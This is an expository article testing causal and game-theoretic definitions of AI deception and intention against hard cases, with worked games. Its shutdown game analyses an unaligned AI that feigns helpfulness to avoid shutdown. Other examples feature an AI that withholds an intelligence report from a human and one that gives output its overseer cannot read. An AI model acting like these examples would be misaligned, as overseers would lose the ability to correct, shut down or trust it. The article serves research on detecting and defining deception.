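# Testing causal and game-theoretic definitions of AI deception and manipulation against hard cases

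## Hard cases as tests, and the causal models the definitions use

Causal and game-theoretic definitions of deception by artificial intelligence (AI) are attempts to state mathematically when an AI system deceives, intentionally influences, or manipulates someone. Most of them model the system and the person as players in a game, represent the game as a diagram of causes and effects, and specify a condition that the game either meets or fails. No definition is generally accepted. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls the concept an open question, and its working definition leaves out intentions.

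Cases are hard partly because the same false belief can have very different causes. Suppose a hotel-booking assistant tells a customer that one room is left when forty are free, and the customer believes it and books in a hurry. The hotel may have sent the assistant an outdated count. Or the assistant may have learned from thousands of hotel advertisements that this phrase tends to follow a question about availability, and would produce it whether or not anyone believed it. Or its developers may have rewarded it for completed bookings, and the phrase became frequent because customers who believed it booked. Customers' false beliefs help explain why the assistant writes the sentence only in the third case. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same causal distinction for language models, between repeating a misconception that the training text favours and favouring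 a false statement for its misleading effect. The outcome also matters, because if the customer disregards the warning, there has been at most an attempt to deceive.

So the verdict turns on what the system was aiming at, what it knew, and what happened to the customer.

### The traditional definition, and how a case tests it

Philosophers have a definition that includes each of these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional version, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb here, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

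The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the traditional definition's clause about knowledge, so that the deceiver need only *not believe* the claim to be true. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael deceives Gertrude on Carson's version but not on the traditional one. This difference matters for machines because a system can produce a claim without having anything that resembles an opinion about it. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises Carson's version.

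Both versions depend on the words "intentionally" and "believe", which engineers have trouble with. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, note that attributing beliefs and intentions to artificial agents is contentious, and their earlier definition avoids both. Their later one keeps the words but redefines them in terms of behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts what it does. Defining deception as a condition on a game also has a practical motive, because a designer can then write down a planned reward scheme, work out whether the condition holds, and perhaps prove that it does not, before training anything.

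A formula of this kind still has to match what people mean by the word, and the way to find out is to run it on examples. A *false positive* is a case that meets the definition although considered judgement says that nobody deceived anyone. The dictionary's "to cause to believe what is false" produces one at once, because it covers a white object that looks red in a certain light. A *false negative* is the reverse, a case of deception that the definition leaves out. The traditional definition, read as requiring a *new* false belief, leaves out the person who props up a false belief that someone else was about to abandon. (Philosophers speak of definitions that are "too broad" and "too narrow", which comes to the same thing.)

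In other cases, people disagree about whether deception occurred. Steffi truthfully tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, among others, allow that one can deceive inadvertently, while Carson, Jennifer Saul and many others deny it and call such cases misleading. An example like this shows which of the two concepts a definition captures, but cannot show that the definition is wrong. Which concept is needed depends on what the definition is for. Ward and Toni's group defended the breadth of their 2022 definition by arguing that safety-critical uses call for a high standard of truthfulness. Someone deciding whom to blame would probably want a narrower definition.

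Five kinds of hard case recur throughout:

- Unintended false beliefs: one submarine sends another the true position of a minefield, noise corrupts the message, and the second submarine's crew ends up with a false belief that nobody aimed at.
- Omissions: an employee who knows that the board forced the chief executive out for mismanagement lets a colleague go on believing a news story about a resignation for health reasons.
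- Self-deception: an agent shifts its own beliefs, or arranges never to learn an awkward fact, and then reports what it believes with perfect sincerity.
- Beneficial persuasion: a government makes organ donation the default, and registrations rise steeply because opting out takes effort.
- No model of the target: a recommender system that registers nothing but clicks comes to favour headlines that leave readers with false beliefs, though no part of it represents what readers believe.

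*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the fourth case, the donor default, as an example of what might be beneficial manipulation, but adds that one could still call it harmful because it overrides people's deliberation.

### A game drawn as a diagram

A small game from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces the formal tools. A worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. From here on, the signaller, $S$, is the agent whose conduct is being judged, and the target, $T$, is the agent whose beliefs or choices $S$ affects. In this game, the worker is $S$ and the firm is $T$.

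The worker gets 5 for a job offer and loses 1 for attending university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 for hiring a lazy one, loses 1 for rejecting a hard worker, and gets 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

A *causal influence diagram* represents such a situation with three kinds of variable. Chance variables are facts about the world that no agent chooses (here the temperament, $X$). Decision variables are the agents' choices ($D_S$ for university, $D_T$ for the job offer). Utility variables are the agents' payoffs ($U_S$ and $U_T$). A diagram with more than one agent is called a multi-agent influence diagram. Arrows show which variables depend on which. An arrow into a decision is called an information link and shows what the agent observes when choosing.

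| Arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X \to D_S$ | The worker knows its own temperament (information link) |
| $D_S \to D_T$ | The firm sees the worker's education (information link) |
| $X, D_S, D_T \to U_S$ | Temperament, education and job offer determine the worker's payoff |
| $X, D_T \to U_T$ | Temperament and job offer determine the firm's payoff |

The graph has no arrow from $X$ to $D_T$, so the firm has to decide without knowing the temperament.

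A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's choice, or the probability of each choice, for everything it might observe: "go to university if hard-working, otherwise stay away" is a policy for the worker. Once both agents have policies, every variable in the diagram has a probability distribution and one can calculate expected payoffs. A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would earn its owner more against what the others are doing. When every agent is playing a best response at once, the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\hat\pi^i$,

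$$\mathbb{E}[U^i \mid \pi^i, \pi^{-i}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U^i \mid \hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i}],$$

where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody else.

The job market has three types of equilibrium. In the first, no worker goes to university, the firm hires all non-graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is 5. In the second, lazy workers don't go and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and hires non-graduates with probability 4/5, so the worker's expected payoff is 4. In the third, every worker goes because the firm hires all graduates but hires non-graduates with probability at most 3/5, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

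This matters for definitions of deception that apply "at an equilibrium". They classify one way of playing the game, so the same game can count as deceptive under one equilibrium but not another. In the first equilibrium here, every lazy worker gets a job that the firm would have refused them had it known they were lazy, even though nobody makes a false statement.

### What a structural causal game adds

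An ordinary game tree specifies who moves when, what each player knows and what payoffs they receive. This is enough to find the equilibria, but it does not by itself determine what would happen if someone intervened to change something in the game. Most definitions of deception and intention depend on the effects of such interventions.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the second equilibrium, the value of going to university differs between a prediction, an intervention and a counterfactual, which need progressively stronger models. The prediction is about workers who are *observed* to go. They are all hard-working, so the value is 5 − 1 = 4. In the intervention, someone *sends* a worker to university regardless of temperament. That worker is as likely to be lazy as not, so the average cost is 1.5 and the value is 3.5. The counterfactual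 is what university would have been worth to a worker who in fact stayed away. Two in three such workers are lazy, so the average cost is 1⅔ and the value is 3⅓.

The definitions use causal models from Hammond and colleagues. In a *causal game*, the arrows must reflect real causation whatever policies the agents adopt, which makes interventions meaningful. A *structural causal game* also moves all the randomness into separate background variables, so every other variable is a fixed function of its causes. To compute a counterfactual, one infers the background variables from what actually happened, makes the change, and recomputes the other variables.

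They also distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards, a distinction that a standard game model leaves implicit. Suppose that someone forces the worker to attend university after the firm has fixed its policy, and the firm never learns of it. In the first equilibrium, the firm's policy may be to reject graduates, whom it never expected to meet, so the worker's expected payoff can drop from 5 to −1.5. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this before it sets its policy. A degree then carries no information, the firm hires everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. A definition of deception that depends on what $T$ would have done if $S$ had been honest must therefore specify whether $T$ still interprets signals in the old way or has had time to adapt.

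A further change to the diagram is to add the missing information link from $X$ to $D_T$. The firm then hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones, whatever their education. Comparing this with the first equilibrium, where it hires everyone, isolates the part of its behaviour that is due to ignorance. The 2022 definition, the deception incentive, relies on this comparison, and so does the 2023 account of belief as acceptance, which means acting as though one knew a proposition to be true. Counterfactual intention instead depends on whether the agent would have chosen otherwise had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

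### The instrumental control incentive

The remaining tool, the *instrumental control incentive*, concerns why an agent might affect something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it for diagrams with a single decision. Using it on the job market therefore requires holding the firm's policy fixed, so that the firm becomes part of the worker's environment.

The idea is to let the decision act through one variable only and see whether the payoff changes. Write $V$ for the variable in question, $D$ for the agent's decision and $U_{V_d}$ for the payoff the agent would get if $V$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, with everything else left as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on $V$, given what the agent observes ($\mathrm{pa}^D$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

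$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{V_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

If the firm hires only graduates, a lazy worker's best policy is to go to university, for a payoff of 5 − 2 = 3. If the worker still goes to university but the firm responds as it would to a worker who had not, the worker gets no job and the payoff is −2. Because the two payoffs differ, the worker has an instrumental control incentive on the firm's decision.

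A quicker test needs no numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram *admits* such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's utility. The path $D_S \to D_T \to U_S$ meets this condition. Temperament does not meet it because, although it affects the worker's payoff, no arrow leads to it from the worker's decision. Admitting an incentive is weaker than having one, since if the firm hires everyone, the path is still there, but the job offer no longer depends on education and the incentive disappears.

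Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts change opinions and opinions change clicks, so the user's opinions lie on a path to reward. That path is removed if the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, and the system still has an incentive to show posts the user would like. This works only if the model accurately predicts the original user's clicks, without including the effect of earlier posts. More generally, the test depends on the diagram being accurate, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the diagram of a real training set-up. They also note that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little data or training to discover the benefit.

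The test also does not distinguish honest influence from dishonest influence. A hard worker who takes a degree to show the firm that he is diligent has the same path through the firm's decision as a lazy worker who takes one to appear diligent. A definition of deception needs a further condition to separate them, and the obvious candidate is a condition on what the firm does not know.

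## Defining deception by the incentive to deceive

Ward and colleagues proposed such a condition in 2022, building up to it in steps. They first defined an incentive to influence $T$, then an incentive to influence $T$ through its ignorance of a particular fact, and finally an incentive to deceive.

### From influence to deception

Take a two-player game at a Nash equilibrium $\pi = (\pi^S, \pi^T)$. $S$ has an *influence incentive* over $T$'s decision if there is some policy $\hat\pi^S$, not a best response to $\pi^T$, that would have led $T$ to decide differently:

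$$D_T(\pi) \;\neq\; D_T(\hat\pi^S, \hat\pi^T) \quad \text{for every best response } \hat\pi^T \text{ to } \hat\pi^S.$$

The sign $\neq$ means that the two decisions differ with positive probability. $T$ has time to adapt in this comparison, so the relevant decision is the one $T$ would make if it knew that $S$ had switched policies.

The formula requires only that $S$'s best policy and some worse policy lead $T$ to different decisions. $S$ can meet this condition without caring what $T$ decides, although the name suggests that $S$ wants to change $T$'s decision.

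The next step adds an information link. Choose a variable $V$ that $T$ does not observe and that $T$'s decision cannot affect, and draw an arrow from $V$ to $D_T$. The rest of the game stays the same, because a decision variable has no built-in rule that would need rewriting. $S$ has a *signalling incentive* about $V$ if it has an influence incentive over $D_T$ in the original game but has none, at any equilibrium, in the game with the link. The reasoning is that if $S$ loses its hold over $T$ as soon as $T$ learns $V$, then the hold depended on $T$'s not knowing $V$. A bribe or a threat would still work on a target who knew. (An $S$ that does best by conveying nothing at all can also have a "signalling" incentive in this sense.)

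$S$ has a *deception incentive* about $V$ if it has a signalling incentive about $V$ and, in addition,

$$D_T(\pi) \;\neq\; D_T^{\,V \to D_T}(\pi^S, \hat\pi^T)$$

for every best response $\hat\pi^T$ to $\pi^S$ in the game with the link. Here $S$'s policy stays as it was, and only $T$'s information improves.

It follows that $T$ must be able to gain from learning $V$. If $T$'s present policy were still optimal after learning $V$, $T$ could keep it and the two sides would be equal. Everitt and colleagues use the same added link to define the value of information, which is positive if the link raises the best payoff a decision-maker can get. A deception incentive therefore exists only where $V$ has positive value of information for $T$, which excludes secrets that make no difference to $T$'s best payoff.

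### The shutdown game

Ward and colleagues' running example is a variant of a standard signalling game by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. An AI, $S$, is aligned with human preferences ($V = 1$) or unaligned ($V = -1$), with equal probability. $S$ knows which it is, and the human, $T$, does not. $S$ either helps humans ($D_S = 1$) or doesn't ($D_S = -1$). $T$ sees this and either leaves $S$ running ($D_T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D_T = -1$). The payoffs are

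$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_T, \qquad U_T = V D_T.$$

Each type of $S$ mildly prefers to act according to its type, but much more strongly prefers not to be shut down. $T$ wants to keep $S$ running if it is aligned and shut it down otherwise.

Suppose $S$ is truthful, helping only if it is aligned. $T$'s best response is to shut down $S$ whenever it doesn't help. But against that policy, an unaligned $S$ gets $1 - 10 = -9$ by not helping and $-1 + 10 = 9$ by helping, so it helps. Truthfulness is therefore not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, $S$ always helps and $T$ shuts it down only if it doesn't help, so $T$ never shuts it down.

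| Expected payoff | $S$ always helps | $S$ is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned $S$ | 11 | 11 |
| Unaligned $S$ | 9 | −9 |
| $S$ on average | 10 | 1 |
| $T$ | 0 | 1 |

The always-helping equilibrium meets each condition. If $S$ played the truthful policy, $T$ would shut it down half the time instead of never, so $S$ has an influence incentive. If $T$ could observe $V$, it would shut down exactly the unaligned AIs whatever $S$ did. $S$ would then have no influence on $T$, so $S$ has a signalling incentive. Finally, $T$ leaves every AI running at the equilibrium, which differs from what it would do if it observed $V$. $S$ therefore has an incentive to deceive $T$ about whether it is aligned.

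This is the right answer, since an unaligned AI that behaves well in order to stay on is about as clear a case of deception as the field has. But the verdict applies to $S$'s whole policy, including the occasions on which $S$ is aligned and its help is sincere. After seeing $S$ help, $T$ correctly gives it a one-half chance of being aligned, and $T$ would do equally well by shutting every AI down. At the equilibrium, $T$ lacks the information to tell the two types apart.

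The job market works the same way. In the equilibrium where nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone, the workers have an incentive to deceive the firm about their temperament, and they act on it by staying at home. The firm would reject the lazy workers if it could observe temperament, or if the workers followed a policy that sent only the hard-working ones to university.

### What Ward and colleagues prove

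No agent $S$ has an incentive to deceive $T$ about a variable $V$ that $T$ already observes. If the link from $V$ to $D_T$ is already there, adding it leaves the game unchanged, and $S$ cannot both have and lack an influence incentive at the same equilibrium of the same game.

In these diagrams, however, an agent who observes a variable sees its true value and makes full use of it. Someone looking at a doctored photograph observes the photograph and not the event, so the modeller has to give each its own variable. A borrower whose contract states the penalty on page 40 is a harder case. If the modeller draws an arrow from the penalty to the borrower's decision, the lender cannot have a deception incentive about the penalty, no matter how cleverly the lender hid it.

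Ward and colleagues call $S$'s policy *truthful* about $V$ if $T$ acts as it would if it observed $V$, whichever best responses to the policy the other players choose. They prove that in a two-player game where $S$ has a signalling incentive, $S$ has a deception incentive if and only if its policy is not truthful. With more players, this equivalence can fail, because $T$ might act as if it observed $V$ under the best responses the players actually choose but not under others they could have chosen. The policy is then not truthful, but $S$ has no deception incentive at that equilibrium.

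They also prove, again for two players, that the target $T$ gets its highest expected payoff when $S$ plays a truthful policy. An extra observation can't hurt a player whose opponent's policy is fixed, because the player can ignore it. So for any policy of $S$, the payoff $T$ could get by also seeing $V$ is an upper limit on what it gets without seeing $V$. Under a truthful policy, $T$ acts as though it saw $V$, so it reaches this limit.

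The theorem has two stated conditions. $S$'s action must affect $T$'s payoff only through $T$'s decision, which excludes a doctor whose false reassurance itself relieves the patient's pain. $T$ must also neither benefit from nor be harmed by merely observing $V$, which excludes the guest of honour at a surprise party.

The proof also requires $V$ to be everything that $S$ could usefully tell $T$, which the paper does not state. Suppose a surveyor can make only one remark about a house, on either the roof or the foundations. Each is sound with probability one half, independently. Buying is worth 3 if both are sound, −1 if only the roof is bad, −5 if only the foundations are bad, and −9 if both are bad, while not buying is worth 0. A buyer who hears only about the roof never buys, because even a sound roof leaves an average value of −1. A buyer who hears only about the foundations buys when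 they are sound, for an expected value of ½ overall. If $V$ is only the condition of the roof, a truthful policy therefore gives the buyer less than a policy of reporting on the foundations, which is not truthful about $V$. The theorem still holds if $V$ is the condition of the whole house.

### SmartVault: an effect that nobody wanted

Ward and colleagues adapt their next example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. An AI, $S$, monitors a vault that contains a diamond with probability one half. $S$ knows whether the diamond is there. It can either make an accurate prediction in coordinates so precise that the human, $T$, cannot understand them, or say plainly that the diamond is there or that it isn't. $S$ earns 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for either plain statement. $T$ earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the diamond is there.

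At every equilibrium, $S$ gives the coordinates, and $T$ learns nothing and guesses right half the time. A plain, true statement would let $T$ guess right every time, so $S$ has an influence incentive. If $T$ could see into the vault, it would need nothing from $S$, so $S$ has a signalling incentive. $T$'s guess is also wrong half the time, so $S$ has an incentive to deceive $T$ at every equilibrium.

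Yet $S$ earns nothing from $T$'s guess, right or wrong. The diagram contains no path from $D_T$ to $U_S$, so $S$ has no instrumental control incentive on $T$'s decision under Everitt and colleagues' test. They note that their concept excludes side effects. The influence incentive includes them because it requires only that $T$ would have guessed differently under some inferior policy. $T$ does not really acquire a false belief either, since it is left with even odds, which are correct.

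Most people would not call this deception. An engineer who answers a layman in equations has failed to explain, and he may be behaving badly if he knows the layman doesn't understand, but he hasn't deceived anyone. Ward and colleagues accept that the case counts as deception, which they say arises as a side effect. They also suggest that later work separate intentional from unintentional deception, and $S$ would not count as deceptive under the intention condition in their 2023 definition.

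The distinction also matters to designers because the two cases need very different remedies. In SmartVault, a reward of slightly more than 1 for a correct plain statement is enough. In the shutdown game, an unaligned $S$ gains 18 by looking helpful, and that gain comes from $T$'s decision. Calling both cases deception incentives hides the difference between a system that is indifferent to its overseer and one that has a strong interest in keeping its overseer ignorant.

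The result for SmartVault reverses if $S$ earns 1 whatever it reports. Every policy is then a best response, so there is no inferior policy for the definition to compare, and $S$ has no influence incentive. $S$ might still give the coordinates every time and leave $T$ as ignorant as before. This is reasonable for a definition of *incentive*, but it means that $T$ can remain uninformed even when $S$ has no incentive to deceive.

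### A report that nobody has read

The remaining example has a structure that the computer scientists Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified in 2007 and called revealing-denying. In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2012) explain that one agent can allow or obstruct the flow of information to another, making the other more or less certain when it decides. They list this pattern separately from signalling, in which the agent has information of its own to communicate, but the 2022 definition covers both.

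$S$ is an AI in a nuclear command system, and $T$ is a human who decides whether to launch ($D_T = 1$) or not ($D_T = -1$). An intelligence report predicts an incoming attack ($V = 1$) with probability $p$, and otherwise predicts none ($V = -1$). $S$ hasn't seen the report but controls whether $T$ receives it. $S$ never wants a launch, so $U_S = -D_T$. $T$ wants to launch if and only if an attack is coming, so $U_T = V D_T$.

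Let $p = 0.3$. If $S$ withholds the report, $T$ decides from the odds alone and does not launch, so $S$ gets 1 and $T$ expects $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If $S$ passes the report on, $T$ launches three times in ten, so $S$ expects only 0.4 and $T$ gets 1. $S$ therefore withholds it. If $T$ had seen the report, it would have acted differently three times in ten, and $S$ could not have influenced its decision. So $S$ has an incentive to deceive $T$ about the report.

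At $p = 0.7$ there is no deception incentive, although $S$ has the same goal as before and knows just as little. $T$ would always launch without the report, which gives $S$ −1, but launches only seven times in ten with it, which gives $S$ −0.4. $S$ therefore passes the report on, and $T$ acts on the truth.

It is hard to find anything at $p = 0.3$ that $T$ is wrong about. $T$ thinks the chance of an attack is 0.3, and it is. Because $S$ never saw the report, its silence is no evidence either way, and $T$ is right not to read anything into it. At an equilibrium $T$ is also responding correctly to $S$'s actual policy of withholding. $S$ may well be doing something terrible, but the natural words for it are "obstruction" or "concealment". (Withholding is a harder matter when the one who withholds knows the truth.)

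Other definitions can leave out intentions without going this far. The definition in the survey *AI Deception* requires the signal to systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. SmartVault meets neither requirement. In the report game, $S$ benefits, but $T$ has no false belief.

### Does breadth give stronger assurance?

Ward and colleagues call the breadth of their definition both a strength and a weakness. They argue that a designer who can verify that a system has no deception incentive in this broad sense has strong assurance that the system is not deceptive in any way. They considered a narrower definition based on honesty, meaning that $S$ accurately signals what it has itself observed. This would exclude the unread report. But they point out that an honest system, unlike a truthful one, could still deceive by manipulating its own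 beliefs.

The argument works only if the definition covers every case of deception, and it misses some. Suppose a used-car seller knows the state of the engine and the brakes, each of which is sound nine times in ten. The buyer cannot check either part, and gains 1 by buying a car with no defect but loses 1 by buying one with any defect. The seller earns money on a sale and always says the car is sound, and the buyer buys it because it probably is. If the buyer could observe the engine and saw that it was good, the buyer would still depend on the seller's word about the brakes, so the seller would still have an influence incentive. The seller therefore has no *signalling* incentive about the engine, and by the same reasoning none about the brakes. Under the definition, the seller has no deception incentive about either part, despite misleading the buyer about both.

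The modeller can fix this case by adding a variable for whether the car as a whole is sound. It is harder to fix the case of a seller who lies about the mileage and also offers a discount, because the discount would sway even a buyer who knew the mileage. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that when influence serves two purposes, they see no clear way to separate the purposes without modelling beliefs explicitly. So a proof that a system has no incentive to deceive is only as reliable as the modeller's choice of variables, and it doesn't cover a system that deceives and persuades with the same action.

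False alarms also do harm, particularly if the designer responds by cutting off influence altogether. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared two ways of training a non-deceptive agent in small games, using the later definition, with its conditions on intention and belief. In one game, only $S$ can see which of three numbers has come up. $T$ bets on a number after hearing $S$'s report, and $S$ earns something when $T$ bets correctly. One time in ten, $S$ would earn more if $T$ bet on the wrong number.

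Training $S$ as though its report could not affect $T$'s bet prevented deception, but $S$ learned nothing, because $T$'s bet was its only source of reward. Sahbane and colleagues say that such an agent also will not persuade, teach or coordinate with a human. Their alternative, shielding, tests each candidate policy for deception and uses a known safe policy instead if it detects any. Shielding found the best honest policy, but they tried it only in toy games with one move each and a fixed policy for $T$, and the test must check every possible state of the game.

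Shielding needs a test that distinguishes honest from dishonest influence. The 2022 deception incentive cannot be used directly because it applies only at an equilibrium. The best honest policy here is not an equilibrium, because $S$ would do better by lying one time in ten. The definition of a truthful policy is not restricted to equilibria and would give the correct result.

A definition this broad is most useful for screening designs. If a designer finds a deception incentive, the AI's best policy leaves someone less informed than they could be and worse off as a result, so the designer should look more closely. Whether to redesign the payoffs, add an explanation or treat the system as an adversary depends on why the incentive exists. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* similarly says that another broad definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to show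 what mechanism produced the behaviour. Under that definition, AI deception is the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

### Which equilibrium?

Ward and colleagues state that when an attack is less likely than not ($p < 0.5$), $S$ withholds the report and has a deception incentive at any Nash equilibrium. This is too strong. At $p = 0.3$ the game has at least these three:

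| $S$'s policy | $T$ launches | $S$ expects | $T$ expects | Deception incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Only on a report of an attack | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Reveal | On a report of an attack, or if no report arrives | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| Withhold | Never | 1 | 0.4 | No |

In the equilibrium where $S$ reveals, $T$ in effect threatens to launch if it hears nothing. $S$ gives in, so $T$ never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it. In the equilibrium where $T$ never launches, $S$ withholds the report and $T$ is as ignorant as in the top row. But $T$ would ignore the report anyway, so $S$ gets 1 whatever it does. $S$ therefore has no inferior policy, and so no influence incentive.

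One response is to consider all the equilibria together, as Hammond and colleagues do with causal questions about games. At $p = 0.3$, $S$ has a deception incentive at *some* equilibrium but not at *every* equilibrium. Someone checking a system for safety would presumably want to ask whether it has the incentive at some equilibrium.

The alternative is to discard equilibria that rest on implausible behaviour. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) adapts several standard methods to these diagrams. One is *trembling-hand perfection*, which keeps only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in games where the players make occasional mistakes. If $S$ sometimes withholds the report by mistake, $T$ will sometimes hear nothing and then do better not to launch, because the chance of an attack is still 0.3. If $S$ sometimes reveals the report by mistake, $T$ will sometimes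 read that an attack is coming and do better to launch. Both non-deceptive equilibria in the table therefore disappear. Ward and colleagues planned to adopt refinements of this general kind.

Refinements can't help when the target isn't at an equilibrium. In a version of the shutdown game where only 40 per cent of AIs are aligned, every AI might help and a trusting human might leave them all running. The human then expects $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, but would expect 0.2 from shutting them all down. Because the human isn't playing a best response, this is not an equilibrium and the definition doesn't apply, although one would say that a person who takes helpfulness as proof of good intentions has been deceived. The game does have an equilibrium with a deception incentive, in which unaligned AIs help two times in three and the human shuts down nine out of ten of the AIs that help. A designer who analysed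 the game would therefore get a warning.

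## Defining intention by the reasons for acting

The unaligned AI in the shutdown game helps in order to stay on, while the human's ignorance in SmartVault is only a side effect. A definition of intention has to distinguish such cases by the agent's reasons for acting.

Attempts to define intention in AI have a poor reputation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a consensus definition as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". Older belief-desire-intention systems have intention built in as a basic component, so they don't help with a system that learned its behaviour in training.

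Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, defined intention with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the idea and built their definition in three steps.

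### One outcome

The first step is to imagine that some other action were certain to bring about the same outcome. If that action would then serve the agent at least as well, the agent intended the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow without being watered, she would no longer want to water them.

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. Suppose he values the payout at 10, the loss of his garage at −2, and the loss of the car, which he mildly regrets, at −1. The fire is then worth 7 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. If the payout were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than the fire, so he intends to get the payout. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth −1, still less than the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the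 car.

A robot surgeon operates on a patient whose brain tumour is certain to be fatal without surgery. The operation rarely works, and the patient dies. The surgery caused the death, but the robot did not intend it, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery gives the robot no reason to hold back. Guaranteeing that the patient would survive without surgery does give it a reason to hold back, so if the operation had worked, the robot would have intended the patient's survival.

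### Several reasons at once

This first version fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6. One benefit alone would not persuade her to give, but all three together make giving worth a net 6.

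| What Alice gets without giving | Worth to her | As good as giving? |
|---|---|---|
| The newsletter | 0 | No |
| One benefit | 4 | No |
| Two benefits | 8 | Yes |
| Two benefits and the newsletter | 8 | Yes, but the newsletter is superfluous |

Guaranteeing any single outcome would not stop her from giving, so under the first version she intends none of them. The second version therefore considers sets of outcomes. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that, when guaranteed together, would make another action just as good, and no smaller set within it would do the same. She therefore intends each benefit, because it forms such a set with one other benefit, but she does not intend the newsletter, which belongs to no such set.

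The definition needs sets because she has more motives than it takes to make her give. If the gift cost 10, giving would be worth only 2, and getting a single benefit for free would be enough to stop her, so the first version would give the right answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced the sets to handle a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one.

### Particular settings

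The surgeon's case needs one more step, because survival and death are two values of the same variable and the robot acts for only one of them. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the model's background variables, which are its only source of randomness. Suppose that surgery would succeed in a fifth of settings, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. If survival is guaranteed without surgery in just those settings, withholding surgery is worth 0.2 on average, the same as operating. Adding the settings in which surgery would fail doesn't change that value, so a minimal set leaves them out.

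The full definition runs as follows. An agent with policy $\pi$ *intentionally causes* the outcomes of some variables $\mathbf{O}$ in a setting $\mathbf{e}$ if one can find

- a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$,
- a set of settings for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ (together called $\mathbf{W}$), with $\mathbf{e}$ among the settings for every variable in $\mathbf{O}$, and
- an alternative policy $\hat\pi$, from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed,

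such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}\big]$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. On the left is what the agent expects from the policy it follows. On the right is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the chosen variables still took the values that the original policy would have given them. If the right side is at least as large, those values were the agent's reason for preferring its own policy.

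Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use nearly the same inequality, but they fix a variable in all settings at once and then treat the best of its possible values as the intended outcome. Under their definition, an agent can intend something it cannot influence, because the best value may be one that only chance produces. For example, a recommender system rewarded for viewing time could intend a user to fall asleep with the app running, but not intend the viewing that its own choices cause.

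The 2024 definition handles two of the earlier games better than the 2022 one. In the shutdown game, the human's policy is held fixed, so the human shuts down exactly the AIs that don't help. Always helping is worth 10 to $S$ on average, and the truthful policy is worth 1. If an unaligned $S$ were guaranteed to stay on, the truthful policy would be worth 11 to either type, more than always helping. An aligned $S$ needs no guarantee, because it would help anyway. With the truthful policy as the alternative, $S$ therefore intends to stay on only in the setting where it is unaligned. Under the 2022 definition, $S$ also intended to stay on when it was aligned and its help was sincere.

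Under the 2022 definition, there is also an incentive to deceive in the job market equilibrium where nobody goes to university. But a lazy worker who was certain of the job would still stay at home, because a degree would gain him nothing and lower his payoff by 2. He does not stay at home *in order to* get the offer, and it seems right not to call him a deceiver.

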